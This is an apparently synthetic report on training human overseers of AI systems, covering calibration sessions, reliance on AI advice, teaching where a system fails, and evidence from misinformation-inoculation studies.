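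Training sets contain many deliberately hard items, while most outputs in live work may be easy to judge. If nine in ten outputs are easy, lowering confidence on every judgment worsens the Brier score from 0.109 to 0.115. If judgments below 85% confidence go to a second person, the overseer's easy judgments would also start going to that person, although they are no less accurate than before. Lowering confidence on every judgment also leaves the judgments in the same order, so a manager could select the same ones for checking by moving the threshold, without any training.

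The trainer should decide which items are easy before the test, using other people's results, which the trial on untrained people during item writing already provides. If the trainer instead sorts items by the overseers' own results, lucky guesses will make some items look easy and exaggerate the difference between easy and hard items.

Real improvement in calibration may be rare. In *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?* (1980), Lichtenstein and Fischhoff retested 15 of the people they had trained three to twelve months earlier, and compared them with 12 untrained people and eight experts who had studied calibration, including themselves. All participants answered 500 questions. The researchers divided the rise in confidence from hard to easy questions by the rise in accuracy, so a ratio of 1 would be ideal.

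| | Untrained | Trained | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence (negative means underconfidence) | 5.7 points | −2.9 points | −6.8 points |
| Calibration score (lower is better) | 0.012 | 0.006 | 0.010 |
| Rise in confidence divided by rise in accuracy | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The trained group had the best calibration score but adjusted to difficulty no better than the untrained group. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff warn that the trained group may have been lucky, because the test was about as hard as their training. The eight experts adjusted best, but they had overcorrected and were all underconfident.

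The trained group called only 10% of their answers certain and were right on 96% of those, while untrained people called 22% certain and were right on 85% of those. A team that skips second checks only when overseers are completely certain would miss fewer errors after such training, even if the overseers had learned only to be more cautious.

### A plan for calibration sessions

No study has tested the following plan as a whole, but each step has a precedent.

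1. **Collect 200 judgments with confidence from each overseer.** This is the number Lichtenstein and Fischhoff used per session. Half the items should be easy and half hard, as in Stone and Opel's experiment, with true and false items in both halves. If the items are long, 100 judgments spread over several days will do. Stone and Opel gave feedback after 100, and *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* notes that estimating one person's miscalibration often takes at least that many.
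2. **Discuss the results in person.** The overseer sees a table by confidence level and another for easy and hard items. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff spent five to ten minutes on this conversation. Stone and Opel also had people repeat the advice in their own words and keep their graphs for the next test.
3. **Give advice that fits the table.** An overseer who is wrong on a fifth of "certain" judgments should use 100% less often. One who is right on 90% of easy items at 80% confidence should be more confident about them. The analysts' results are the reason to correct both errors.
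4. **Repeat with new items.** Since nearly all the learning in the 1980 experiments followed the first feedback, the second set should show most of what the training can achieve.
5. **Stop when average confidence is within 5 points of accuracy over 200 judgments** and the overseer is not underconfident by more than 5 points on the easy items. Otherwise, give feedback again and stop after the third set, the length of Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's shorter course.

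Some overseers will meet this standard on the first set and need no calibration training. For those who still miss it after the third set, a manager can use their calibration tables to decide which of their judgments need a second check.

The 5-point limit is a stricter version of a rule in the analysts' course, which told people they were not yet calibrated if their expected score on 20 questions was more than two questions away from their actual score. With so few questions, luck matters too much. A perfectly calibrated person with 75% accuracy would fail about 19% of the time, and someone ten points overconfident would pass about 61% of the time. With a limit of 5 points over 200 judgments, these failure and pass rates fall to about 9% and 6%. With only 100 judgments, they are about 20% and 15%, so a result near the limit needs to be checked with another set.

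An organisation with no one to lead the conversations could try software. In *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice (2023) tested an app with 153 business students, who made 52 forecasts of college football games over 11 weeks. Less than 30 minutes of the more challenging training modestly reduced overconfidence and improved Brier scores. The researchers call this only a proof of concept, so a team that uses an app should still test its overseers on easy and hard items.

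Overseers can also think of a reason their verdict might be wrong before they state their confidence. *Are You Really Sure?* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared this method with feedback on calibration and with treating each answer as a bet. Both this method and feedback brought confidence closer to accuracy than no training did, but people found this method more demanding and liked it less. It is best kept for overconfident overseers, since it encourages doubt even where doubt is not justified.

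Ma and colleagues also tested calibration in people making decisions with an AI system's advice, which is the closest of these experiments to AI oversight. People whose confidence the researchers had calibrated rejected less of the system's correct advice and made better decisions overall. But they accepted its wrong advice as often as before, so overseers need separate training in when to trust a particular AI system.

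Calibration training generalised only to a limited extent in Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's experiments, so calibration on practice items may not carry over to an overseer's professional subject. Until a team has tested whether it does, the team should also send a random sample of high-confidence judgments for a second check. If an overseer is right on only 38 of 50 judgments made at 90% confidence, a sample of 20 would contain about five mistakes, rather than the two expected at 90% accuracy.

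## Teaching overseers when to rely on an AI system

An overseer can reject a system's wrong answer and then trust its next one as much as before. Judging a claim and judging its source are separate skills, and overseers need both because they seldom have time to check everything. Reliance means acting on an AI system's answer, which is appropriate when the answer is right and excessive when the answer is wrong.

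### What people learn from a system's record

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how an adviser's record of right or wrong advice affects people's reliance on it. In four experiments, 934 people answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and said how confident they were. They then discussed five questions with an adviser, usually a language model, and answered those again. In the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the right answer always, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's answer.

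The last three columns give the share of people who took the adviser's side in that fifth conversation, according to its earlier record.

| Experiment | Feedback after each conversation | Participant's own answer to the fifth question | Always right | Right half the time | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Very unsure | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | No | Very unsure | 90% | 88% | 89% |
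| 3, conversation | Yes | Sure and right | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3, conversation | No | Sure and right | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3, one-line hint | Yes | Sure and right | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3, one-line hint | No | Sure and right | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4, AI adviser | Yes | Sure, right or wrong | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4, human adviser | Yes | Sure, right or wrong | 51% | 45% | – |

When people received feedback, they relied less on an AI adviser that had been wrong, but in experiment 1 most still followed one that had just made four errors in a row. Without feedback, the adviser's record made no significant difference to how much people relied on it.

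Experiment 3 gives the best comparison because the researchers assigned feedback at random. The adviser's last answer was always wrong, and people relied on it excessively if they gave up a correct answer to follow it. Feedback reduced excessive reliance on the bad adviser from 48% to 21%, but raised it from 38% to 67% for the good adviser, whose earlier answers had been reliable. With about 50 people in each group, a rise that large is unlikely to be chance. This rise may matter more to overseers because they mostly review systems that are usually right. If they learn only that a system has a good record, they may accept its rare errors.

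Trust in the AI advisers was high from the start. In experiment 4, people who disagreed with the adviser in the first conversation deferred to it 83% of the time, before it had a track record.

Conversation also made wrong advice more persuasive. In experiment 3, 42% of people followed wrong advice after a conversation, compared with 17% after a one-line hint. An overseer who can question a system should therefore write down their own verdict before asking it to defend its answer.

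### Noticing errors without distrusting the system

People in these experiments noticed errors. In the conversations without feedback in experiment 3, participants who disagreed with the adviser early on ended up agreeing with it 81% of the time when it was right and 48% of the time when it was wrong. Yet in the last conversation they relied on the always-wrong adviser as much as on the always-right one. Jones and colleagues suggest that people were sure enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

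Even people who reach that conclusion may not act on it. In experiment 1, participants who received feedback on four wrong answers rated the adviser's reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% of them still followed it. They also thought it about equally likely that the adviser was mistaken and that somebody had instructed it to mislead them. The difference matters in AI oversight because a system that deceives on purpose needs a different response from one that makes mistakes.

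Being right made an AI adviser more persuasive mainly with people who were confident in their own answers. Jones and colleagues pooled the first and last conversations, in which the adviser's record could not explain the result. Advisers persuaded people 81% of the time when arguing for the right answer and 71% when arguing for the wrong one. The gap was about one percentage point for people who had been 50% confident in their own answer and about 17 points for those who had been 90% confident. Almost all of the gap came from people who were both right and confident, because they were harder to mislead. With one-line hints, there was no such gap, so the advantage may depend on hearing the argument.

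This protection is limited, because 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. People who enjoy effortful thinking were slightly harder to persuade, but people who said they knew more about a subject were not.

Practice with known answers gives overseers the feedback that live work usually lacks. Much of what they learn about a system's reliability will therefore come from training, so the training has to show them the system's actual record. Ordinary practice sets are unsuitable for this purpose because about half of their items are false by design, and an overseer could mistake that proportion for the system's error rate.

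The participants in Jones and colleagues' study, mostly students, could not look anything up and had nothing to gain from being right, and the model was instructed to argue for a given answer. Overseers with time and sources should resist wrong advice better, but nobody has measured by how much.

### How expectations carry over between tasks

Most AI systems do several kinds of work and are better at some than at others. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) tested whether people judge an AI's reliability separately for each kind. 240 US adults worked with one simulated assistant on three tasks of ten questions each. The researchers had fixed its accuracy at 30% for checking grammar, 60% for planning a day's travel and 90% for answering questions about pictures. For each question, participants either answered themselves or let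 the assistant answer. They then saw the correct answer and estimated the assistant's chance of being right next time.

Participants carried their expectations over from one task to the next. A participant whose estimate was ten points higher at the end of one task began the next with an estimate three to four points higher. Biswas and colleagues count any carry-over as an error. That is debatable, because a real system that does badly at one task may well do badly at others. In this experiment, though, the carry-over was misleading because the assistant's accuracy on one task had no bearing on its accuracy on the next.

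Within a task, people's estimates moved in the right direction but only about half as far as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, would require. Suppose an overseer expects a system to be right 80% of the time, and holds this belief as firmly as if it came from ten earlier answers. The system then gets three out of ten right. The revised estimate should be

(10 × 0.80 + 3) / (10 + 10) = 55%.

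An overseer who moves half as far would still expect about 68%, when the true figure may be 30%.

That average combines two different reactions. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, August 2026) reanalysed the same data and found that 67% of the estimates did not change after feedback. The rest moved almost as far as Bayes' rule requires. People may have changed their minds slightly without changing their estimates, so this doesn't prove that they learned nothing. But participants who never changed their estimate in 30 questions finished about 30 points from the assistant's real accuracy on average, compared with 21 for everyone else.

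Biswas and colleagues also note that feedback can change what people believe about a system without changing how much they rely on it. They did not test how often this happens, and the best evidence for it is still the low reliability ratings in Jones and colleagues' first experiment. In the original analysis, by contrast, people's choices depended mainly on how accurate they thought the assistant was, and less on confidence in their own ability. A trainer should therefore record both what overseers say about a system and which of its answers they accept.

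### What instruction has achieved

People who have taken a general course on AI can still be misled by its errors. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to instruct them and how to evaluate their output. Half the physicians, chosen at random, were offered unaltered recommendations, while the other half were offered recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases. About 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

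| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

This result does not show whether the training helped, because every physician had to complete it before the trial began comparing good advice with partly flawed advice (Akhtar, 2025, *Trust or Verify?*, the trial's registration). To measure the training's effect, researchers would also have to give the flawed advice to untrained physicians. Assuming that the training made no difference when the advice was good, it would have prevented about half the damage if the untrained physicians had scored 60%, and almost none if they had scored 73%.

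The trial also did not include physicians who worked without ChatGPT, so some of the 14-point gap may come from losing good advice in three cases, not from following bad advice. The physicians who received flawed advice also resisted many of the errors. If they did as well as the other group on the three unaltered cases, they still chose the right diagnosis in about 62% of the cases with flawed advice.

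In an experiment reported in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026), French pupils aged 13 to 15 took a two-hour workshop on how language models work and fail. They practised evaluating a chatbot's answers and improving their questions to it. Two days later, 76 of them and 40 pupils who had not taken the workshop solved six science problems with a chatbot's help. Each problem came with a suggested question for the chatbot. Half of these questions left out necessary information, so the chatbot tended to give a vague or incomplete answer.

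The workshop pupils were better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct. After using an incomplete question, they asked a follow-up 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the other pupils. Their own final answers scored slightly higher (11.4 out of 20 against 10.3). But the researchers had to assign whole classes by timetable, and 27 pupils who attended the workshop missed the test, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The pupils also mostly saw inadequate answers, which are easier to notice than plausible falsehoods. Clerc and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Puppart and Aru in which a short AI course did not reduce overreliance on ChatGPT's incorrect recommendations.

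Telling people about a particular system beforehand seems to have little effect on how much they trust it. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, asked 418 British adults to rate their trust in 15 AI assessments of skin lesions. Some first saw examples in which the system was confident and others saw examples in which it was unsure, but this made no difference. One group also learned that rotating or blurring a photograph could greatly change the system's assessment. Only this warning reliably changed people's ratings, and the effect was small.

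Participants' ratings did not get closer to the system's real accuracy over the 15 cases. This fits Jones and colleagues' results, because nobody told the participants which assessments were right. The cases people saw explained about 6% of the variation in their trust ratings, and the introduction explained about 5%. Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases mattered far more than the introduction, but their main comparison exaggerates the difference. It uses the distance between each person's ratings and the system's accuracy on that person's cases, which would vary from one set of cases to another even if everyone gave the same ratings.

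### Help at the moment of decision

An organisation can show a warning beside each output instead of relying on what overseers remember from a course. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 72 physicians. The physicians diagnosed six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, which contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic-light colour. The rating was the average of scores from three language models of different families.

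The group with this help scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Qazi and colleagues provided both kinds of information together, so they could not separate the two effects. The rating for each case is the more likely cause, because a benchmark score does not change with whether a particular recommendation is right or wrong.

The trial's registration required participants to have at least ten hours of training on language models, so the help worked for people who were already trained. This is the best evidence that training and help can be combined, but it doesn't show what either achieves alone. The 7.6 points can't be compared with the 14 points lost in the earlier trial, because the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT.

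A 20-hour training course for 100 overseers takes 2,000 working hours, and part of it has to be repeated when the system changes. Showing overseers ratings as they make each decision takes almost none of their time, but if the ratings come from three models, each output needs three extra model runs. The ratings also fail when the three models make the same mistake as the original system, and a green light beside a plausible falsehood could make overseers less careful. Anyone who introduces such ratings should therefore measure separately how well overseers do when the rating is wrong.

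Showing a rating has a further drawback when overseers' verdicts train a model. Those verdicts are useful partly because they are independent of AI systems, and a visible rating would pull them towards other models' outputs. These overseers should see a rating only after recording a verdict, if at all.

### Evidence on teaching where a system fails

Overseers can also learn which kinds of question a particular system tends to get wrong. Mozannar and colleagues (2023) taught people such patterns for GPT-3.5-turbo, an early OpenAI model, but the training did not make people more accurate when they answered questions with the model's help. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) argue in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* that accuracy was the wrong measure, because someone may know that the model will fail on a question and still be unable to answer it.

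Stringham and colleagues taught the same patterns to 20 people and measured whether they could predict the model's failures. Eighteen improved, and the average gain was large (0.88 standard deviations). However, the participants were doctoral students and their friends, they saw the same questions before and after the lesson, and the study had no untaught comparison group.

The lesson also made predictions less accurate in some subjects. Correct predictions rose from 13% to 87% for questions about global facts, but fell from 64% to 12% for moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% for machine learning. In the subjects that got worse, participants seem to have applied descriptions to questions that did not clearly match them, so a vague warning can be worse than no warning.

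A trainer can use two numbers to decide which patterns are worth teaching. Stringham and colleagues define the error ratio as the number of wrong answers in a group divided by the number of right ones, and coverage as the group's share of all the system's errors. In this invented example, experts checked 1,000 outputs and found 100 errors.

| Type of output | Outputs | Wrong | Error ratio | Coverage |
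|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal citations | 60 | 24 | 0.67 | 24% |
| Unit conversions | 20 | 8 | 0.67 | 8% |
| Summaries of a supplied text | 500 | 20 | 0.04 | 20% |
| Everything else | 420 | 48 | 0.13 | 48% |

Legal citations are the best pattern to teach, because they are often wrong and account for almost a quarter of the errors. Unit conversions look just as risky, but with only 20 examples, their true error rate could be anywhere from about 22% to 61%. Summaries produce nearly as many errors as citations, but 96% of summaries are correct, so a warning about them would usually be a false alarm. Teaching overseers about citations and unit conversions would still leave 68% of the errors to be found by ordinary checking.

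Better systems may have fewer error patterns to teach. Stringham and colleagues counted a group as worth teaching if at least a third of the answers in it were wrong. On one set of school maths problems, GPT-3.5-turbo had five such groups, which covered 38% of its errors. The stronger GPT-4o had only one, which covered 11%. Both models are now old, and the errors of current models may be even more scattered.

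### A procedure for teaching where a system fails

No study has tested these steps together. They use the system's real outputs throughout, so that overseers do not learn an invented error rate.

1. **Draw a random sample of the system's recent outputs from live work.** Experts label each one right or wrong. A collection of known errors will not do, because it contains no right answers to compare them with.
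2. **Sort the outputs by topic, task and type of question, and calculate the error ratio and coverage of each group.** Find the patterns in one half of the sample and confirm them in the other, since some groups will look bad by chance. A threshold of 0.5 is only a starting point. In medicine, a group with one wrong answer in four may deserve a warning.
3. **Describe each pattern so that people can recognise it before they know the answer.** A language model can draft the descriptions from a list of errors. In Stringham and colleagues' tests, simply giving a model the errors often came close to the known patterns, while the more elaborate method from the 2023 experiment did worse. Two people should then sort the same 50 outputs using the descriptions, and the trainer should rewrite any description on which they often disagree.
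4. **Turn each pattern into an instruction to check.** "Open every legal citation" is better than "distrust legal citations". Even in that group 60% of the outputs are right, so an overseer who rejected them all would usually be wrong. The system's record should determine how much an overseer checks, and the result of the check should determine the verdict.
5. **Practise on random outputs from each group.** In the example, 25 citations would include about ten errors and 25 summaries about one. Overseers first see only the request and estimate the chance that the system got it right. They then judge the output and learn the answer. This practice should be separate from exercises with written false items, and overseers should know that those exercises contain far more errors than real work does.
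6. **Show a running total for each group**, such as "15 of 25 citations right". People often leave their estimate unchanged after a single result, and Biswas and colleagues suggest testing whether totals work better. Afterwards, overseers can keep the totals as a one-page summary. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recommends plain reports of this kind, because a benchmark score of 85% means little to most people.
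7. **Test overseers on new outputs**, including some that fit none of the patterns. For each group, record how often they accept right outputs and how often they accept wrong ones, so that general suspicion of AI does not pass for skill.
8. **Draw a new sample whenever the system changes.** A new version may no longer fail at citations and may have started to fail elsewhere. Until experts have labelled the new sample, overseers should treat the old patterns as out of date and check outputs of every type.

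## Keeping trained overseers from rejecting accurate outputs

Training that makes overseers more suspicious can do harm even when they catch more errors, because most of the outputs they review may be correct. Suppose 20 of an AI system's 1,000 outputs are false. An overseer who rejects 60% of the false outputs and 20% of the correct ones catches 12 errors and wrongly rejects 196 correct outputs. If training raises those rates to 75% and 34% without improving the overseer's ability to tell false outputs from correct ones, the overseer catches 15 errors and wrongly rejects about 333 correct outputs, which is about 46 more wrong rejections for each additional error caught.

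An ordinary practice set hides this cost because half of its items are false.

| | Practice set (500 false, 500 true) | Live work (20 false, 980 true) |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught before training | 300 | 12 |
| Errors caught after training | 375 | 15 |
| Correct outputs rejected before training | 100 | 196 |
| Correct outputs rejected after training | 170 | 333 |

In the practice set, catching 75 more errors while wrongly rejecting 70 more accurate outputs looks like slight progress. In live work, a second person who checks every rejected output now has to read 348 instead of 208, and finds three more errors. If the developer trains a model on the verdicts, the training data will include 137 more correct answers labelled "false".

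Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much worse a missed error is than a wrong rejection. In signal detection theory, the threshold with the lowest total cost is

c = ln[(true outputs ÷ false outputs) × (cost of a wrong rejection ÷ cost of a missed error)] ÷ d′.

For an overseer with a d′ of 1.1 and the same 1,000 outputs, the formula gives these results:

| A missed error costs as much as | Best c | Errors caught (of 20) | Correct outputs rejected (of 980) |
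|---|---|---|---|
| 10 wrong rejections | 1.44 | 4 | 23 |
| 49 wrong rejections | 0 | 14 | 285 |
| 100 wrong rejections | −0.65 | 18 | 528 |

Reluctance to object is therefore not always a fault. The experts who checked an AI system's scores for teaching videos had a c of about 0.7. With 2% errors, that would be the right setting if a missed error did a little over 20 times as much harm as a wrong rejection. The table also shows that no threshold achieves much at this level of skill. An overseer whose d′ rose to 1.5 could catch the same 15 errors with only 196 wrong rejections.

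### What misinformation games did to belief in true news

The best evidence on whether training adds skill or only suspicion comes from games that teach people to resist misinformation. Their designers call the method inoculation because, like a vaccine, it exposes players to a weakened form of the threat, in this case examples of manipulation. *Bad News* takes about 15 minutes and covers six techniques, such as impersonation and conspiracy theories. *Go Viral!* takes about five minutes and deals with COVID-19. Early studies mostly reported that players rated false headlines as less reliable afterwards. Some also collected ratings of true headlines but left them out of the main analysis.

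Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, restored those ratings to the analysis. They found five papers with usable data and calculated each person's AUC and a separate measure of bias. The last column shows, in standard deviations, how far players moved towards answering "false".

| Study | People | AUC before | AUC after | Shift towards "false" |
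|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Bad News*, first evaluation (2019) | 13,564 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.40 |
| *Bad News*, compared with *Tetris* (2020) | 96 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| *Bad News*, headline set A (2020) | 480 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.39 |
| *Bad News*, headline set B (2020) | 480 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.07 |
| *Bad News*, long-term experiment 1 (2021) | 58 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 1.40 |
| *Bad News*, long-term experiment 2 (2021) | 54 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
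| *Go Viral!*, study 1 (2021) | 1,771 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| *Go Viral!*, study 2 (2021) | 151 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.84 |

Most of the improvements in AUC were too small to distinguish from chance, while the shift towards "false" was clear in every row except headline set B. In the second *Go Viral!* study, AUC rose reliably, but it also rose from 0.84 to 0.86 among people who had not played. In the 2020 study, people who played *Tetris* instead of *Bad News* shifted towards "false" by only 0.12.

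The first evaluation is weak evidence of an exception because it had only two true headlines, both about familiar news. One reported that President Trump wanted to build a wall on the Mexican border, and the other that Brexit would happen in 2019. Players' AUC rose and they hardly changed their ratings of true headlines, but they had already rated these two at 6.1 out of 7 on average before the game, and general suspicion was unlikely to make them doubt such well-known stories. The false headlines were obscure inventions, such as a delay to *Game of Thrones* over a salary dispute. The *Tetris* study used similarly obscure true headlines, including one about low television ratings for the Super Bowl, and players came to doubt true and false headlines alike.

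Still, "did not improve discrimination" is a stronger conclusion than these numbers support. Average AUC did not fall in any group of players and rose slightly in most. In the *Tetris* study, the 95% confidence interval for the improvement runs from −0.11 to 0.29 standard deviations, so the effect could be as large as the 0.24 that practice on labelled headlines produced. The reanalysis does show that the added suspicion was usually larger than any added skill.

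In *Re-Examining the Bad News Game*, Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham then retested the most favourable result for the game. In 2023, Iyengar and colleagues had reported a clear benefit among 1,002 people in India, and reanalysis still found one (AUC increased by 0.45 standard deviations). However, everyone in that study saw one set of headlines before the game and another after it, so the improvement may have occurred because the second set was easier. Seabrooke and colleagues gave the same headlines to 150 Indian participants and swapped the order of the two sets for half of them. Neither discrimination nor bias changed significantly.

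Easier headlines cannot be the whole explanation, though. About 75 of the new participants saw the headlines in the original order. If that order had produced the 2023 result, they should have improved too, but they only became more suspicious. The samples may have differed, since Iyengar and colleagues recruited through universities and the retest used a paid online panel. The retest was also designed to detect an effect of 0.30, so it could easily have missed a smaller one.

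### Why the reanalyses disagree

Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025), in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, reached the opposite conclusion from 33 experiments with 37,025 people. Both games and short videos helped people tell misinformation from reliable information, without making them more suspicious or more credulous overall. The hierarchical Bayesian model they used estimates the effects in all the experiments together, so it can detect a small improvement that single experiments miss.

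The scoring method explains part of the wider dispute. Many of the original papers subtracted the average rating of false headlines from the average rating of true ones and treated any increase as better discernment. Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke (2023), in *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment*, showed that this difference can change even when people are no better or worse at telling true headlines from false ones. They modelled people of equal skill (d′ = 1) who rate headlines from 1 to 7. The difference is 0.997 if these people spread their ratings over the whole scale, 1.184 if they demand more evidence before giving a high rating, and 2.180 if they mostly answer 1 or 7.

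In a 2022 experiment with 1,216 *Bad News* players, the difference in average ratings increased, but AUC barely moved (0.82 before and 0.83 after) and players became more inclined to answer "false". A trainer who averages overseers' ratings could likewise think overseers have become more skilled when they have only learned to sound more decisive.

But scoring cannot explain why Simchon and colleagues disagree with Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, since both teams used signal detection theory. The choice of studies is a more likely reason. The larger, newer analysis includes videos as well as games, and Stafford points out in *Helping people spot misinformation* that all 33 of its experiments came from the research group that promotes inoculation. If the experiments share a flaw, such as false headlines with unrealistically clear signs of manipulation, adding more of them does not remove it.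 Stafford doesn't claim to have found such a flaw and, after seeing the analysis, thinks inoculation is more likely to work.

Studies from outside the group have been less favourable. Stafford cites a 2024 experiment by Hoes and colleagues in which participants became more sceptical but no better at telling true from false. Seabrooke and colleagues cite a similar result from Graham and colleagues, whose 353 Canadian students rated a larger number of true posts than participants in the original study did.

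A separate meta-analysis, *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, pooled individual data from 30 experiments with 30,530 people. Inoculation and media literacy lessons made people more likely to answer "false" but no better at telling true from false. However, to turn ratings into true/false answers, the researchers had to exclude people who gave middle ratings, about 28% of participants. These were probably the least certain participants, whom training might have helped most.

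The choice of headlines probably also matters. With two or three true headlines per test, one unusually famous or obscure headline can determine whether a study finds general suspicion. Within a single experiment, for example, players became more suspicious when they rated headline set A, whose true headlines had started at 4.5 out of 7, but not when they rated set B, whose true headlines had started at 5.1.

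The games probably make players a little better at telling true headlines from false ones, at least for headlines like those their designers use. They often also make players more suspicious, but this appears only when the true headlines are hard to recognise. For overseer training, the dispute is mainly a reason to measure both effects on plenty of hard true items. The size of either effect may be quite different for overseers, because they can check what they read, whereas the players rated single posts by how reliable they seemed.

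People judging news also start out somewhat suspicious, while people who receive an AI system's advice tend to accept too much of it. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, pooled 67 articles covering 194,438 participants and found that people were somewhat better at recognising false news than true news (a difference of 0.32 standard deviations). Some added suspicion could therefore help people overseeing AI, up to a point that depends on how often the AI is wrong and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

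### Feedback that restores belief in true items

The inoculation researchers also tested a remedy by having players of *Bad News* or a similar game, *Harmony Square*, practise on labelled posts after the game (Leder, Schellinger and colleagues, 2024, *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*). Only the first two of the paper's six experiments assigned people to groups at random.

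In experiment 1, 191 people rated 12 posts, nine false and three real, and then played *Bad News*. Afterwards they rated 12 new posts. Half of the participants also named the manipulation technique, if any, in each new post, and then learned whether the post was real and whether their rating was right. A week later, everyone rated the original 12 posts again without feedback.

People who only played the game rated false posts slightly lower than before (by 0.14 standard deviations) and real posts about the same. Compared with them, the feedback group lowered its ratings of false posts by a further 0.56 and raised its ratings of real posts by 1.03. The larger gain was on real posts, even though these made up only a quarter of the exercise. Feedback also made results vary less from person to person.

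The feedback in this experiment counted an answer as right only if it was near the correct end of the scale, so it may have taught people to give extreme ratings. That would inflate the difference between real and false posts, as Higham and colleagues describe. Experiment 2 addressed this with a group that learned only whether each rating was on the right side of the midpoint. Feedback still helped, so extreme ratings cannot explain the whole effect. Both experiments used only three real posts per test, and ratings of those posts were not very consistent with one another.

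Experiments 3 to 6 took place inside the public versions of the games, and each had 419 to 2,558 players. The researchers compared players from before and after they added the feedback exercise, so other changes over time could have affected the results. Feedback again helped mainly with real news.

Seabrooke and colleagues list bias-free results for three of these experiments, and skill improved much less by this measure. In experiment 4, the largest, discrimination rose by 0.06 standard deviations with feedback and fell by 0.05 without it, though the fall was not significant. Players shifted towards "false" by 0.35 without feedback but by only 0.16 with it. In experiment 5, neither measure changed significantly. In experiment 6, discrimination rose by 0.19 and players became slightly more willing to accept headlines.

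Feedback thus seems to limit suspicion more dependably than it builds skill. This is a good reason to tell overseers each time they reject a true item and explain why the item is correct. Feedback doesn't guarantee that suspicion won't rise, though, since practice on labelled headlines added some despite the feedback.

### Whether seeing errors makes people distrust everything

Ordinary users of AI systems often trust them just as much after seeing errors. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* surveyed users and found that 49% said false statements by a language model had not changed their trust, while 20% reported a small loss of trust and 31% a large one. About one in nine said they adjusted their trust to the stakes. One of them trusted an answer completely when an error would be harmless, but only 70 to 80% when it had to be right.

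This is some reassurance that errors do not automatically lead to general distrust, but it is weak evidence about trained overseers. The survey measured self-reported trust, not whether people rejected correct answers. The people who reported "unchanged" trust also include those who were sceptical from the start, and unchanged trust can be a problem if the system keeps making errors.

The survey also suggests how quickly trust can drop. Some participants had not known that language models invent things until the questionnaire showed them an example. One wrote that "now every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure". During training, overseers see dozens of convincing errors within a few hours, all chosen because they are hard to catch. Telling them that real work contains far fewer errors may not be enough, so a trainer should also measure whether they act on this.

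### Testing overseers on outputs known to be correct

*Known Good, Known Bad* (Lavinda, 2026) tests judgments about scientific results the way a laboratory checks an instrument, using samples whose values are already known. The evaluator receives a report that an expert has verified and, separately, versions of it that each contain one deliberate error. The altered versions measure how often the evaluator detects errors, while the verified report measures unfounded doubt, since any fault the evaluator claims to find in it is imaginary.

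Each report goes through three stages:

1. The evaluator receives a routine request to assess the results.
2. A message says that a teaching assistant thinks something is wrong, without saying what.
3. The evaluator receives a request to go through the data line by line and point out anything impossible or inconsistent.

Lavinda tried this on ChatGPT with a student's synthesis of adipic acid, using one correct report and five altered ones. ChatGPT found three of the five errors in the first stage and all five in the second. For the correct report, it calculated the right yield (about 55.5%) and did not change it. But its responses became more doubtful after the vague criticism, and in the third stage it called the melting point "almost too good" for such a moderate yield. That combination is not suspicious, because a chemist can lose much of a product and still have a pure sample of the rest.

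The pilot consisted of six conversations, and Lavinda alone judged the answers, knowing which reports contained errors. The evaluator being tested was an AI system, so the results don't show how people would respond. The pilot's vague criticism is still useful for testing overseers, because it resembles what happens when a colleague or a second AI system flags an output. A trainer can attach such a note to correct and false outputs equally often, so that it doesn't indicate which are false, and tell overseers about this after the test. If they reject more correct outputs with the note than without it, they are responding to the criticism and not to the evidence.

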